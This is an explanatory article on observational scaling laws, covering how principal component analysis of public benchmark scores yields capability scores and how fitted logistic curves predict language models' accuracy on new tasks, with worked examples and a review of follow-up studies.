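# Observational scaling laws: predicting language model capabilities from public model families

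## What is an observational scaling law?

An observational scaling law is a statistical trend that predicts how well a language model will do on one task from its results on other, standard tests. Researchers fit the trend across many existing models from different developers instead of training a series of models for the purpose. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) introduced the method and its name in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, using about 100 public models. The method is called "observational" because, as in an observational study in medicine, the researchers don't control how the models were trained. The sample also isn't random. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that a company may release only the models that did well in its own tests.

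### Why not train a series of models?

Someone who has written a new benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) usually wants to know both how today's small models do on it and whether stronger models will solve it. Researchers also want to know how a technique's benefit changes with stronger models. A way of prompting models to reason step by step might help a weak model a little and a strong one a lot, or the gain might vanish in the stronger model. The direct way to find out is to train models that differ only in scale, but most researchers cannot afford to do that.

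Developers publish model families, each a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with roughly the same recipe. For example, Meta's Llama-2 family has models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. However, open families typically include only three to five sizes.

The usual measure of scale is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that go into pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. A common estimate is

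training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how the parameter should change. Llama-2 7B has 7 × 10^9 parameters and trained on 2 × 10^12 tokens, so its training compute is

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs.

Llama-2 70B was trained on the same number of tokens, so its training compute was about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOPs. The family therefore spans only a factor of ten in compute, with one model between the smallest and the largest.

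A compute scaling law relates training compute to performance within one controlled series of models. The classic form, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues described in 2020, predicts loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The relation is approximately a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same percentage. On logarithmic axes the models fall roughly on a straight line, which researchers extend to predict the loss of larger models. Two models are enough to set the line's slope and height, so a family of three leaves very little data to check the fit. When Ruan and colleagues tried extrapolating from single families, they typically needed at least five models, and even then the forecasts from each of the two families they tested were good on one task and poor on another.

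Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) faced the same limit in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, which studies whether larger models will get better at imitating how people answer surveys and behave in experiments. They had a controlled series of 85 models, but its largest training budget was 10^20 FLOPs, less than 1/800 of the compute used to train Llama-2 7B. Those models were too weak to show reliably how accuracy rises as loss falls, so the team used 35 public models from seven families to estimate that relationship.

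### Why accuracy needs a curve

Loss can be any positive number, but accuracy must stay between 0 and 1, so a straight line can predict impossible accuracies. If accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.60 when compute grows tenfold, a straight line predicts 0.80 after the next tenfold increase, 1.00 after a second, and 1.20 after a third.

A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, avoids the problem by working with odds. Raising accuracy from 0.40 to 0.60 changes the odds of a right answer from 2:3 to 3:2, a factor of 2.25. The curve multiplies the odds by 2.25 at every further tenfold step, giving predicted accuracies of 0.77, 0.88 and 0.94, which approach 1 without passing it.

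*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a more intuitive reason for the shape. A model scores near 0 on a benchmark that is far too hard for it and near 1 on one that is far too easy. Between these extremes, the score rises roughly linearly with ability. Smoothing the corners where these three sections meet produces an S-shaped curve.

On some tests, the bottom of the S is above zero. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice test with four options gets about a quarter of the answers right, so Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, start the curve for such tests at 0.25. An accuracy of 0.26 on a four-option test is therefore close to no measurable ability, and a group of models that all score about that much gives little indication of where accuracy will start to rise.

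### Why compute alone does not work across families

If one family has too few sizes, we could plot all families on one graph of accuracy against training compute, but the data that Ruan and colleagues collected show a problem with this. MMLU, the benchmark in the table, tests general knowledge with four-option questions.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Training compute (10^22 FLOPs) | MMLU accuracy |
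|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.58 |
| XGLM-7.5B | 7.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-12B | 12 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.26 |
| Yi-6B | 6 | 3.0 | 10.8 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-7B | 7 | 2.4 | 10.1 | 0.60 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 7 | 2.5 | 10.6 | 0.31 |

Phi-2, XGLM-7.5B and Pythia-12B used almost the same training compute, but Phi-2 answers more than half the questions correctly while the other two do barely better than guessing. Their average accuracy, about 0.37, doesn't represent any of the three. CodeLlama-7B used more than four times as much compute as Phi-2 but scores far lower.

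Much of the difference comes from the training recipe, meaning every choice other than scale. Phi-2's developers used synthetic data, which is text generated by other models, and CodeLlama's developers trained it further on program code. Fitting one curve through all six points treats these choices as noise. The curve may still give a fair average, but an average isn't enough for someone asking about a particular model.

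### The three assumptions

Ruan and colleagues get around this by placing something between compute and the task of interest. In words, they assume that:

1. A model's scores on many benchmarks reflect a small number of underlying capabilities.
2. Those capabilities predict performance on other tasks, and the relation is the same for every family.
3. Families differ only in how they turn training compute into capabilities.

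Summarizing a model's capabilities takes more than one number, but only a few. Yi-6B scores higher than CodeLlama-7B on MMLU (0.64 to 0.31), while CodeLlama-7B scores higher on HumanEval, a programming test (0.34 to 0.16), so no single ranking fits both results. But scores on tests of related skills tend to rise and fall together, which means a few numbers per model can summarize a long list of results. These numbers are the model's capability scores, and the 2024 paper normally uses three.

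Model families can be pooled because they share the same relation between capabilities and tasks. If two models have the same capability scores, they should do equally well on a new task, whoever built them and however much compute was used to train them. The method can therefore accommodate Phi-2, whose benchmark results are high for its compute, because predictions are based on those results. Relying on benchmark results is also the method's main weakness. If benchmark questions leaked into a model's training data (contamination), its capability scores will be too high, and so will the predictions for tasks that did not leak. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions do not account for contamination.

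Within a model family, each tenfold increase in compute should add about the same amount to a capability score. The size of that gain and the starting level are specific to each family and together make up its family efficiency. Real families may be less uniform, because a developer can change the recipe between model sizes, a possibility also noted in the 2024 paper.

Researchers need the assumption about compute only to predict the performance of models that nobody has trained yet. An existing model's capability scores come from its benchmark results, so a researcher can predict GPT-4's performance on a new task without knowing its training compute, which OpenAI has not published.

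### Three different predictions

Claims that "performance is predictable" can refer to quite different exercises, and they differ in how much the forecaster has to know.

The 2024 paper mainly predicts how an existing model will perform on a new task. The forecaster needs the model's results on the standard benchmarks, plus results on the new task from a range of other models whose benchmark results are also known. Forecasting is useful partly because it saves money and partly because it helps show whether performance on the new task follows from ordinary capabilities at all. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) don't require every model to have taken a fixed set of benchmarks. They fill the gaps in a large table of public scores using whichever results each model has.

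A developer who has trained the smaller models in a family wants to predict how a larger one would score before paying to train it. The larger model has no benchmark results yet, so the forecaster uses its planned number of parameters and training tokens, and estimates the family's efficiency from the smaller models. If each family has its own starting level and slope, as in the 2024 paper, this requires trained models of at least two sizes. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) uses the same slopes for all families, so one trained model is enough to estimate a family's starting level. This requires the extra assumption that more parameters and more tokens help every family equally.

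For a future model from a family that does not exist yet, neither benchmark results nor a family efficiency is available, because both come from testing the family's models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about both the 2024 method and *Sloth*. Extending an existing family's compute line would tend to forecast too low, because the line leaves out improvements in training methods. The paper instead relates the capability of the best models to release date or compute, extends that trend, and converts the projected capability into a benchmark score. This requires a dated record of past leading models and the assumption that the AI industry will keep progressing at the same pace, which benchmark data cannot confirm in advance.

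The confusion usually arises because a test of the method on existing models sounds like a forecast of future ones. When Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) from weaker models, they fitted the curve without GPT-4's agent scores but used its ordinary benchmark scores to make the prediction. In May 2024 they also published predictions for future models. They fixed the formula in advance, but no one can use it to calculate a new model's performance until someone has run that model on the standard benchmarks. In July 2024 they added a clarification to the paper that its predictions rest on benchmark results, not training compute.

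### Where the method came from

One of two lines of work leading up to 2024 tried to extend compute scaling laws from predicting loss to predicting benchmark performance. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the benchmark performance of GPT models in 2020, and in early 2024 David Owen fitted logistic curves to public models from many families, using training compute as the only predictor of performance. Because Owen's curves don't use information about a model's family, they are easy to apply to future models but imprecise for any particular model, for the reasons in the table above.

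The other line came from psychology, where researchers have long used factor analysis to ask whether many test scores reflect a few underlying abilities. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied it to 29 language models and found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Larger models tended to score higher on all three. David Ilić, and later Ilić with Gilles Gignac, found one dominant factor in a much larger set of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran open models through the same tests. These studies described the structure of scores but did not offer a way to predict a stronger model's results on a new task.

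The 2024 paper joined the two by replacing the compute in Owen's curves with capabilities taken from benchmark scores. Most of its successors keep that core and change one part. *Sloth*, from the end of 2024, changed how model families are handled in order to predict larger members. A year later, Cai and colleagues, a partly overlapping group, developed the statistics of that approach more fully, including prediction intervals for models that nobody has evaluated. Ho and colleagues dropped compute and families. They give each model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, so that models released years apart can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

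Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, return to predicting capabilities from training compute. They model near-best performance rather than the average. For a given amount of compute, they estimate the level that only the top few percent of models exceed after their developers have trained them further to follow instructions or reason. This estimate is useful to a developer who has a budget and wants to know what good practice can achieve with it.

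Researchers have also recently revisited what capability scores measure. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, a 2026 factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks, one factor accounts for 75% of the variance. Having one dominant factor is convenient for prediction, but it may also mean that popular benchmarks all test much the same thing. Kearns suspects that the main capability score is largely a stand-in for model size, and proposes a model that separates the two. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) extends the method beyond text, using a capability score from text benchmarks instead of the parameter count to predict the loss of models that handle both images and language.

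## How are many benchmark scores reduced to a few capability scores?

Ruan and colleagues calculate capability scores with principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that replaces the columns of a table with fewer new ones while losing as little information as possible. Each new column is a weighted sum of the old ones. The arithmetic is easiest to follow on an invented table with four models and two benchmarks.

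### A worked example

| Model | Knowledge | Programming | PC-1 | PC-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| D | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

PCA begins with centring, which means subtracting each benchmark's average from every score on it. Both averages here are 0.50, so model A's scores become −0.14 and −0.27. Zero now means average for this group of models, so capability scores can be negative.

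Now picture the models as points on a graph, with knowledge on the horizontal axis and programming on the vertical one. The points lie close to a rising line, because the models that know more also tend to program better. The first principal component, PC-1, is the direction in which the points are most spread out (the direction of greatest variance). In this table it runs 0.6 across for every 0.8 up. These two weights are its loadings, and their squares add up to 1, which fixes the scale. Model A's score on PC-1 is

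0.6 × (−0.14) + 0.8 × (−0.27) = −0.30.

PC-2 is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to PC-1. With two benchmarks, only one such direction exists, and its loadings are 0.8 and −0.6. Because the second loading is negative, a model scores high on PC-2 by doing better on knowledge, and worse on programming, than expected from its general level. Model A's PC-2 score is 0.8 × (−0.14) − 0.6 × (−0.27) = 0.05. A table with eight benchmarks has eight components, each at right angles to all the others, and the analyst keeps only the first few.

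The squared PC-1 scores add up to 0.20 and the squared PC-2 scores to 0.01. Their total, 0.21, equals the sum of the squared centred benchmark scores. PC-1 therefore accounts for, or "explains", 0.20/0.21, or 95%, of the variance. We can roughly reconstruct the original table from the PC-1 scores alone. Model A's PC-1 score of −0.30 gives a knowledge score of 0.50 + 0.6 × (−0.30) = 0.32 and a programming score of 0.26, against actual scores of 0.36 and 0.23.

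Programming has the larger loading because the models differ more on it. Dividing each column by its standard deviation would remove this effect and, in this example, make the two loadings equal. Ruan and colleagues centre the scores but don't rescale them, since most benchmarks are already scored from 0 to 1. Benchmarks on which models differ more therefore count for more. In their data, scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, run from 0.27 to 0.89, while scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, run only from about 0.32 to 0.60. Three components could explain nearly all the variance in such a table and still describe TruthfulQA rather badly.

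### Filling in missing scores

PCA needs a complete table, but evaluations sometimes fail and leave gaps. Suppose model B's programming score is missing. The analyst usually starts by filling the gap with the average of the other three models' scores, 0.52. The analyst then runs PCA on the completed table and replaces the guess with the value that PC-1 implies for model B. This value is 0.47, lower than the first guess because B is below average on knowledge. The analyst repeats the PCA and the replacement until the value stops changing, at about 0.32.

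Model B's actual score is 0.45. The estimate is too low because using PC-1 alone makes B look weak at everything, and B's relative strength in programming can't be inferred from its knowledge score. Ruan and colleagues use only PC-1 for this step because it was the most robust choice in their early experiments. Less than 1% of their scores were missing, so such errors can't have mattered much. When they test predictions on stronger models, they calculate the averages, loadings and filled-in values from the weaker models alone, so that information about the test models does not leak into the fit.

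### What the 2024 analysis found

The main table in the 2024 paper covers 77 base models (models that have only been pretrained) from 21 families. Its eight benchmarks are MMLU and TruthfulQA; ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande for commonsense reasoning; GSM8K for mathematical word problems; HumanEval for programming; and XWinograd for languages other than English. The first principal component (PC-1) explains nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explain about 97%. If the eight benchmarks were uncorrelated and had equal variance, three components would explain only 37.5%.

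For models trained further to follow instructions, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, three components explain 98.6% of the variance in benchmark scores. That table has seven benchmarks, which makes a high percentage slightly easier to reach.

Some of the overlap comes from the choice of tests. Three of the eight measure common sense, and XWinograd uses the same kind of puzzle as Winogrande. Ruan and colleagues warn that the analysis depends heavily on which models and benchmarks go into it. A table with more unusual tests might need more components.

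"Observational scaling laws" interprets each component by its loadings, which are the weights it gives to the benchmarks. PC-1 is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, so the paper calls it general capability. PC-2 emphasises mathematics and code, and the paper calls it reasoning. PC-3 mostly reflects programming.

A weighted sum of benchmark scores keeps rising when one of the scores is stuck. As the Pythia family grows from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, its MMLU accuracy stays at about 0.25, the level of guessing, while its HellaSwag accuracy rises from 0.27 to 0.70. Two stronger models, Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B, by contrast, almost tie on HellaSwag (0.87 and 0.88) but differ on MMLU (0.70 and 0.79). Ruan and colleagues report that PC-1, a weighted sum of this kind, separates models across at least five orders of magnitude of scale, which no single benchmark in their set does.

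PC-1 alone still misses some patterns. As model size increases, TruthfulQA scores fall from 0.48 to 0.33 for Pythia but rise from 0.38 to 0.60 for Qwen1.5.

### Factor analyses of other leaderboards

Psychologists usually prefer factor analysis to PCA. The two methods look similar, but factor analysis adds an error term for each test:

PCA: scores = loadings × components

Factor analysis: scores = loadings × factors + test-specific error

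The error term covers whatever affects only one test, such as confusing instructions or an unusual answer format. The factors then only have to account for what the tests share.

Despite this difference, a few dimensions account for most of the variation in scores in analyses of several leaderboards. Ilić's 2023 analysis found one factor that explains 85% of performance on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors that account for 82% of the variation across 29 models. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different tests and factor analysts often report percentages of only the variance that tests have in common, leaving out the variance specific to each test.

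The three-factor model from Burnell, Hao and colleagues fitted the data poorly. Kearns notes that it scored 0.70 on the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1 and on which researchers conventionally want at least 0.90. Burnell, Hao and colleagues had expected a poor fit because they had only 29 language models. Ilić and Gignac later started with 3,862 language models and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. They tried to group the tests according to a leading theory of human cognitive abilities, with separate factors for abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but found no acceptable fit. The data did fit a model with one general factor, which explained about 66% of the variance, and a second factor that combined reading, writing and specialist knowledge. This is good evidence that benchmark scores move together, but also a reason to be careful about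 assuming that language models have the same separate abilities as people.

Zhang and colleagues ran PCA on six newer and mostly harder benchmarks in 2026. Three components explained about 95% of the variance, close to the 2024 figure, although going from six scores to three is a smaller reduction than going from eight to three. They also used post-trained models to estimate the 98th percentile of each component at each level of training compute. This percentile clearly rose with compute for PC-1 but was almost flat for PC-2 and PC-3.

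This seems to contradict the 2024 paper, in which the lower components also rise with compute inside each family, though less closely than PC-1. Both results can be right, because PC-2 is a different quantity when the benchmarks differ, and a trend inside each family can disappear when the families are pooled. A high percentile of PC-2 is also hard to interpret, because PC-2 contrasts some benchmarks with others. The top scorers are the models most skewed toward one side of that contrast, which need not be the best models, so a flat curve may just mean that the most skewed models are equally skewed at every scale. The lower components are probably more useful for telling training recipes apart than for estimating the gains from more compute.

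### Where do the names come from?

A computer calculates the loadings, but a person, or more recently a language model, has to name the components, using labels such as "reasoning". Naming them is difficult partly because many different sets of components fit the same data equally well.

In the invented table, PC-1 and PC-2 describe model D as well above average in general, with a slight lean towards knowledge. Turn both axes until they line up with the sides of the graph, and the description becomes 0.22 above average on knowledge and 0.21 above average on programming. The points haven't moved and no information has gone. The same works in three dimensions. If S is the table of capability scores and L the table of loadings, then for any rotation R,

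S × L = (S × R) × (R⁻¹ × L),

so the rotated scores and rotated loadings reproduce the benchmark results exactly as well as the originals.

PCA chooses PC-1 to capture as much variance as possible, then PC-2 to capture as much as possible of the rest. Factor analysts usually rotate their factors afterwards so that each has large loadings on a few tests and small ones on the others, which makes the factors easier to name. Rotating the first three components redistributes variance among them, so it can change PC-1's 80% share but not their combined 97%. Rotation can also change how the components are named, but it doesn't change predictions that use a weighted sum of all three scores.

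"Reasoning" is also a problematic name for PC-2 because a model can raise its PC-2 score by getting worse at some benchmarks. PC-1 is an average of all the benchmarks with only positive weights, and PC-2 is at right angles to it, so PC-2 must have some negative weights. Ruan and colleagues responded to this concern by trying non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative weights. They interpreted the resulting components as reasoning and language understanding, among others, and scores on these rose smoothly with compute within model families. But two of the components were correlated, so they don't measure separate abilities, and the components have no natural order to show which ones an analyst could drop. The results support the idea that the benchmarks contain something like a reasoning dimension, though they also give a different list of capabilities from the same scores.

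The list changes again with other tests and another method. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports eight factors, including "long-document comprehension" and "social and ethical judgment". Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, helped to name the factors by summarising the tasks with the most influence on each one. The labels were consistent across the models used as judges, though they could still depend on the wording of the prompt. This consistency suggests that the tasks in a group have a recognisable theme, but it can't show that the grouping is better than one obtained by rotating the factors.

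Cai and colleagues match each of four skills to one benchmark: mathematics to MATH, instruction following to IFEval, common sense to HellaSwag, and logical and linguistic reasoning to BIG-Bench Hard. This is more transparent because a reader who doubts the label "mathematics" can look at the questions in MATH.

### Does PC-1 measure capability or model size?

Larger models do better on almost every test, so a method that extracts what the tests have in common may simply measure model size. Kearns also argues in the Oxford master's thesis that this has happened in both the factor analyses and observational scaling laws, and that PCA makes the problem worse by ignoring measurement error.

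The thesis analyzes the scores of 4,395 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. No language model had beaten the average human rater on these problems when researchers assembled the benchmark. The subtasks range from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them. An ordinary factor analysis of the scores gave one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance. The number of parameters accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor, and 53% on the first principal component (PC-1) from a typical principal component analysis (PCA) of the same data.

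Those strong relationships don't settle the question, because if more scale makes models more capable, a good measure of capability should correlate with scale. Suppose children aged five to fifteen all took the same reading and arithmetic tests. Older children would mostly do better on both, so PC-1 would follow age closely, but it would also reflect a real difference in what the children can do.

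PC-1 seems to reflect more than model size. As a preliminary step, Kearns subtracted from each score what the model's parameter count would predict, and most of what the subtasks have in common remained. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest shared dimension shrank by about a fifth. Models of the same size can also score very differently, as Qwen-7B and CodeLlama-7B do on MMLU.

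### The structured capabilities model

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, keeps the error term from factor analysis and adds model size as an influence on each capability:

benchmark scores = loadings × capabilities + test-specific error

capability = weight × log(parameters) + whatever size does not predict

Kearns also converts the accuracies to a logistic scale first. The thesis compares versions with and without the size term. On the logistic scale, the results were:

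| Measure | Without size | With size | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | 0.984 | 0.978 | higher |
| RMSEA | 0.062 | 0.068 | lower |
| AIC | 222,038 | 218,743 | lower |
| BIC | 222,703 | 219,439 | lower |

CFI and RMSEA measure how closely a statistical model reproduces the correlations between tests. AIC and BIC combine the likelihood of the data with a penalty for the number of parameters in the statistical model. Adding language model size as a variable improves AIC and BIC but makes CFI and RMSEA slightly worse, so the evidence for including it is mixed.

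The change to the logistic scale seems to explain why the dominant factor disappears, although the thesis says that including size reveals that factor to be an illusion. On the logistic scale, the three largest factors account for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance without the size term, and for 41%, 36% and 14% with it. These three factors still correlate with size, which accounts for between 38% and 55% of the variation in each.

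Kearns then compared the two approaches as forecasting tools. The test left out one subtask at a time, estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, and used the weakest 80% of models to learn how those capabilities relate to the missing subtask. The strongest 20% then served as the test. Kearns used five components or factors, where Ruan and colleagues normally use three. Averaged over all 19 subtasks, the squared errors on the logistic scale were:

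| Predictor | Average error | Average without Temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 | 0.89 |
| Principal components | 1.473 | 0.99 |
| Number of parameters only | 3.561 | 2.35 |

The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks. If the two methods were equally good, it would do at least that well by chance about 18% of the time, and Kearns found no statistically significant difference between them (p = 0.637). About 70% of the gap in average error comes from one subtask, Temporal sequences, on which both methods did badly. So the thesis does not establish that the structured model predicts better than PCA.

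The thesis gives too little attention to the bottom row of the table, which shows that the principal components predicted better than the number of parameters on all 19 subtasks. The components therefore very likely capture more than model size.

The argument about measurement error is stronger, at least in principle. In the invented table, if an easy answer format made model B's programming score 0.10 too high, its PC-1 score would be 0.08 too high. Adding benchmarks reduces this effect. With eight equally weighted benchmarks, each loading is about 0.35, so the same error would raise PC-1 by only 0.035, while a real gain of 0.10 on all eight would raise it by 0.28. PC-3 is much less protected because, in the 2024 analysis, it mostly reflects programming, which only HumanEval tests directly. Nearly all of any error in a HumanEval score would therefore carry over to PC-3. Neither method helps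 much with errors that affect many benchmarks, such as those caused by training a model family on data that resemble all of them.

Kearns calls the criticism only tentative when it is applied to forecasting larger members of particular families. The thesis also covers just one collection of multiple-choice tasks. Its sample of 4,395 models is less varied than one might expect from its size, because developers often publish many modified versions of one base model. In Zhang and colleagues' data from the same leaderboard, 633 models derive from Llama-3 8B alone.

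### Does a predictor have to be a real ability?

A capability score probably doesn't have to represent a real mental faculty to be useful for forecasting. It only needs a stable relationship with the task of interest, just as a credit score can predict whether someone will repay a loan without being a faculty of the mind. *From Benchmarks to Skills* uses "skill" to describe how scores vary together and makes no claim about psychological traits. On this view, Kearns's finding that PC-1 follows size is much less of a problem for predicting how a stronger model will score than for understanding what models are like.

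The distinction matters more when developers use capability scores to make decisions. Ruan and colleagues suggest that PC-1 could serve as a target for pretraining. A developer would try changes to the data or architecture on small models, keep those that raise PC-1, and then check them at full scale. This assumes that whatever raises PC-1 will also raise performance elsewhere, which a correlation across existing models does not guarantee.

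In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) also treat benchmark scores as weighted sums of a few hidden factors, but they try to identify how one factor influences another. They control for the base model, since models built on the same base inherit many of the same strengths and weaknesses. In their results, general problem-solving influences instruction following, which in turn influences mathematical reasoning. If that is right, better instruction following should improve mathematics scores, while extra training in mathematics need not improve instruction following. A developer could test this by training models both ways. Jin and colleagues inferred the order from existing models because retraining on that scale is so expensive, so their result depends on whether controlling for the base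 model removes enough of the other differences between training recipes.

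## How are capability scores turned into predictions on a new task?

An analyst can predict a language model's accuracy on a new test from its capability scores by using a formula fitted to other models that have already been run on the test. Ruan and colleagues use a logistic curve, which they fit to weaker models and check on stronger ones.

### The formula and how to fit it

The curve predicts a model's error E, which is 1 minus its accuracy:

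E ≈ h × σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's scores on PC-1, PC-2 and PC-3. The weights β₁, β₂ and β₃ set how much each score counts for this test, and α shifts the curve. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and h is the curve's upper limit on error.

The published formulas predict accuracy instead, which reverses the signs of the weights and of α:

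accuracy ≈ (1 − h) + h × σ(P), where P = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

P combines the three capability scores into one number for the task. If h is 1, P is the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer, so P = 0 means an accuracy of 0.5. If h is 0.97, accuracy cannot fall below 0.03. Ruan and colleagues let h range from 0.8 to 1, and 1 fits best for most of their tasks.

The procedure has four steps:

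1. Run PCA on the weaker models' benchmark results to get the loadings and those models' capability scores.
2. Find the values of β₁, β₂, β₃, α and h that minimise the sum of squared differences between the weaker models' predicted and actual results on the new test.
3. Apply the same loadings to a stronger model's benchmark results, and put the resulting capability scores into the curve.
4. If a more intuitive unit is useful, convert P into an amount of training compute.

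The second step fits only five numbers, but the weaker models may give little information about them. Improving from 1% to 2% accuracy roughly doubles a model's odds of a right answer but barely changes the sum of squares. If nearly all the weaker models score close to the floor, many different curves fit them about equally well but diverge for stronger models. The 95% confidence intervals that Ruan and colleagues calculate can therefore be wide when few models score above guessing.

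### Worked example: two-digit multiplication

For multiplying two-digit numbers, the fitted formula is

P = 3.60 × PC-1 + 4.24 × PC-2 + 8.05 × PC-3 − 2.68, with h = 1.

Each component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so the formula can also use the scores directly. The table shows this calculation for two Llama-2 models, with weights and scores from Ruan and colleagues. Each contribution is a benchmark's weight times the model's score on it.

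| Benchmark | Weight | Llama-2 7B score | Contribution | Llama-2 70B score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.62 | 0.4380 | 0.710 | 0.6983 | 1.131 |
| ARC-C | 1.95 | 0.5307 | 1.035 | 0.6732 | 1.313 |
| HellaSwag | 0.55 | 0.7774 | 0.428 | 0.8733 | 0.480 |
| Winogrande | −0.63 | 0.7403 | −0.466 | 0.8374 | −0.528 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.14 | 0.3898 | 0.055 | 0.4492 | 0.063 |
| XWinograd | 6.80 | 0.7549 | 5.133 | 0.8245 | 5.607 |
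| HumanEval | 6.52 | 0.1280 | 0.835 | 0.2988 | 1.948 |
| Constant | | | −8.000 | | −8.000 |
| P | | | −0.27 | | 2.01 |

The logistic function turns these values of P into predicted accuracies of 0.43 for Llama-2 7B and 0.88 for Llama-2 70B. About half of the difference in P comes from HumanEval, the programming test. XWinograd has a slightly larger weight but accounts for only a fifth of the difference, because the two models' scores on it are close.

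The regression estimates three weights, one per component, and the seven benchmark weights follow from those three and the loadings. A benchmark can therefore get a large weight just because it belongs to a component that correlates with arithmetic performance among the weaker models. XWinograd's weight doesn't show that practice on its multilingual puzzles makes a model better at multiplication.

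### Llama-2-equivalent compute

A value such as P = −0.27 means little to most readers, so Ruan and colleagues also express it as the training compute that a Llama-2 model would need to reach the same P. The conversion relies on their assumption about model families. Within family f, each capability score should follow a straight line against the logarithm of training compute C:

S ≈ θ_f × log C + ν_f

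For each component, θ_f is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute (with base-10 logarithms), and ν_f sets the height of the line. Substituting this into the formula for P gives

P ≈ w_f × log C + b_f,

where w_f is the sum of each β times its θ_f, and b_f is the sum of each β times its ν_f, plus α. Within a single family, an observational scaling law therefore turns into an ordinary compute scaling law.

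Ruan and colleagues support the assumption by showing that PC-1 is nearly linear in log compute within each family (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect straight line). A high R² is weaker evidence for families with few models, since three rising points often lie close to a straight line.

The analyst doesn't have to estimate θ_f and ν_f separately. It is enough to calculate P for the Llama-2 models and fit a line to P against their known compute. For two-digit multiplication, with C in units of 10^21 FLOPs, that line is

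P = 2.22 × log₁₀ C − 4.45.

Llama-2 7B used 84 units, and log₁₀ 84 is 1.924. Its P is therefore 2.22 × 1.924 − 4.45 = −0.18, which gives an accuracy of 0.46. Llama-2 70B used 840 units, so its P is 2.04 and its accuracy is 0.89.

These predictions nearly match the 0.43 and 0.88 from the benchmark formula because the line was drawn through the Llama-2 models' values of P. The small differences are the distances between those values and the line. The agreement shows that P rises almost linearly with log compute in this family, but it isn't an independent check on the multiplication forecast.

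Solving the equation for C converts any model's P into Llama-2-equivalent compute:

log₁₀ C = (P + 4.45) / 2.22

For Llama-2 7B, the benchmark formula's P of −0.27 corresponds to 7.6 × 10^22 FLOPs, close to the 8.4 × 10^22 that Meta actually used. The conversion is more informative for other families. Phi-2, Pythia-12B and XGLM-7.5B used nearly the same compute but scored 0.49, 0.12 and 0 on HumanEval. The published weights give these predictions for two-digit multiplication:

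| Model | Actual compute (10^22 FLOPs) | P | Predicted accuracy | Llama-2-equivalent compute (10^22 FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2.3 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 27 |
| Pythia-12B | 2.2 | −1.37 | 0.20 | 2.4 |
| XGLM-7.5B | 2.3 | −2.14 | 0.11 | 1.1 |

A Llama-2 model would need about twelve times Phi-2's compute to match Phi-2's predicted performance on multiplication. This multiple depends on the task, so a figure for a model's equivalent Llama-2 compute is incomplete without the task's name. On three-digit subtraction, for example, the published formula gives Phi-2 an equivalent compute of only 8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs, less than a third of the figure for multiplication.

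### The hold-out test

A curve that fits the models an analyst already has can still predict stronger models poorly. In their standard hold-out test, Ruan and colleagues therefore fit the curve only to models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B, which took 8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs to train. Of the 77 base models in their main table, 47 are within this limit, and the other 30 are the test set.

The measure of success is mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual accuracy. Its square root is easier to interpret. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical miss of 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

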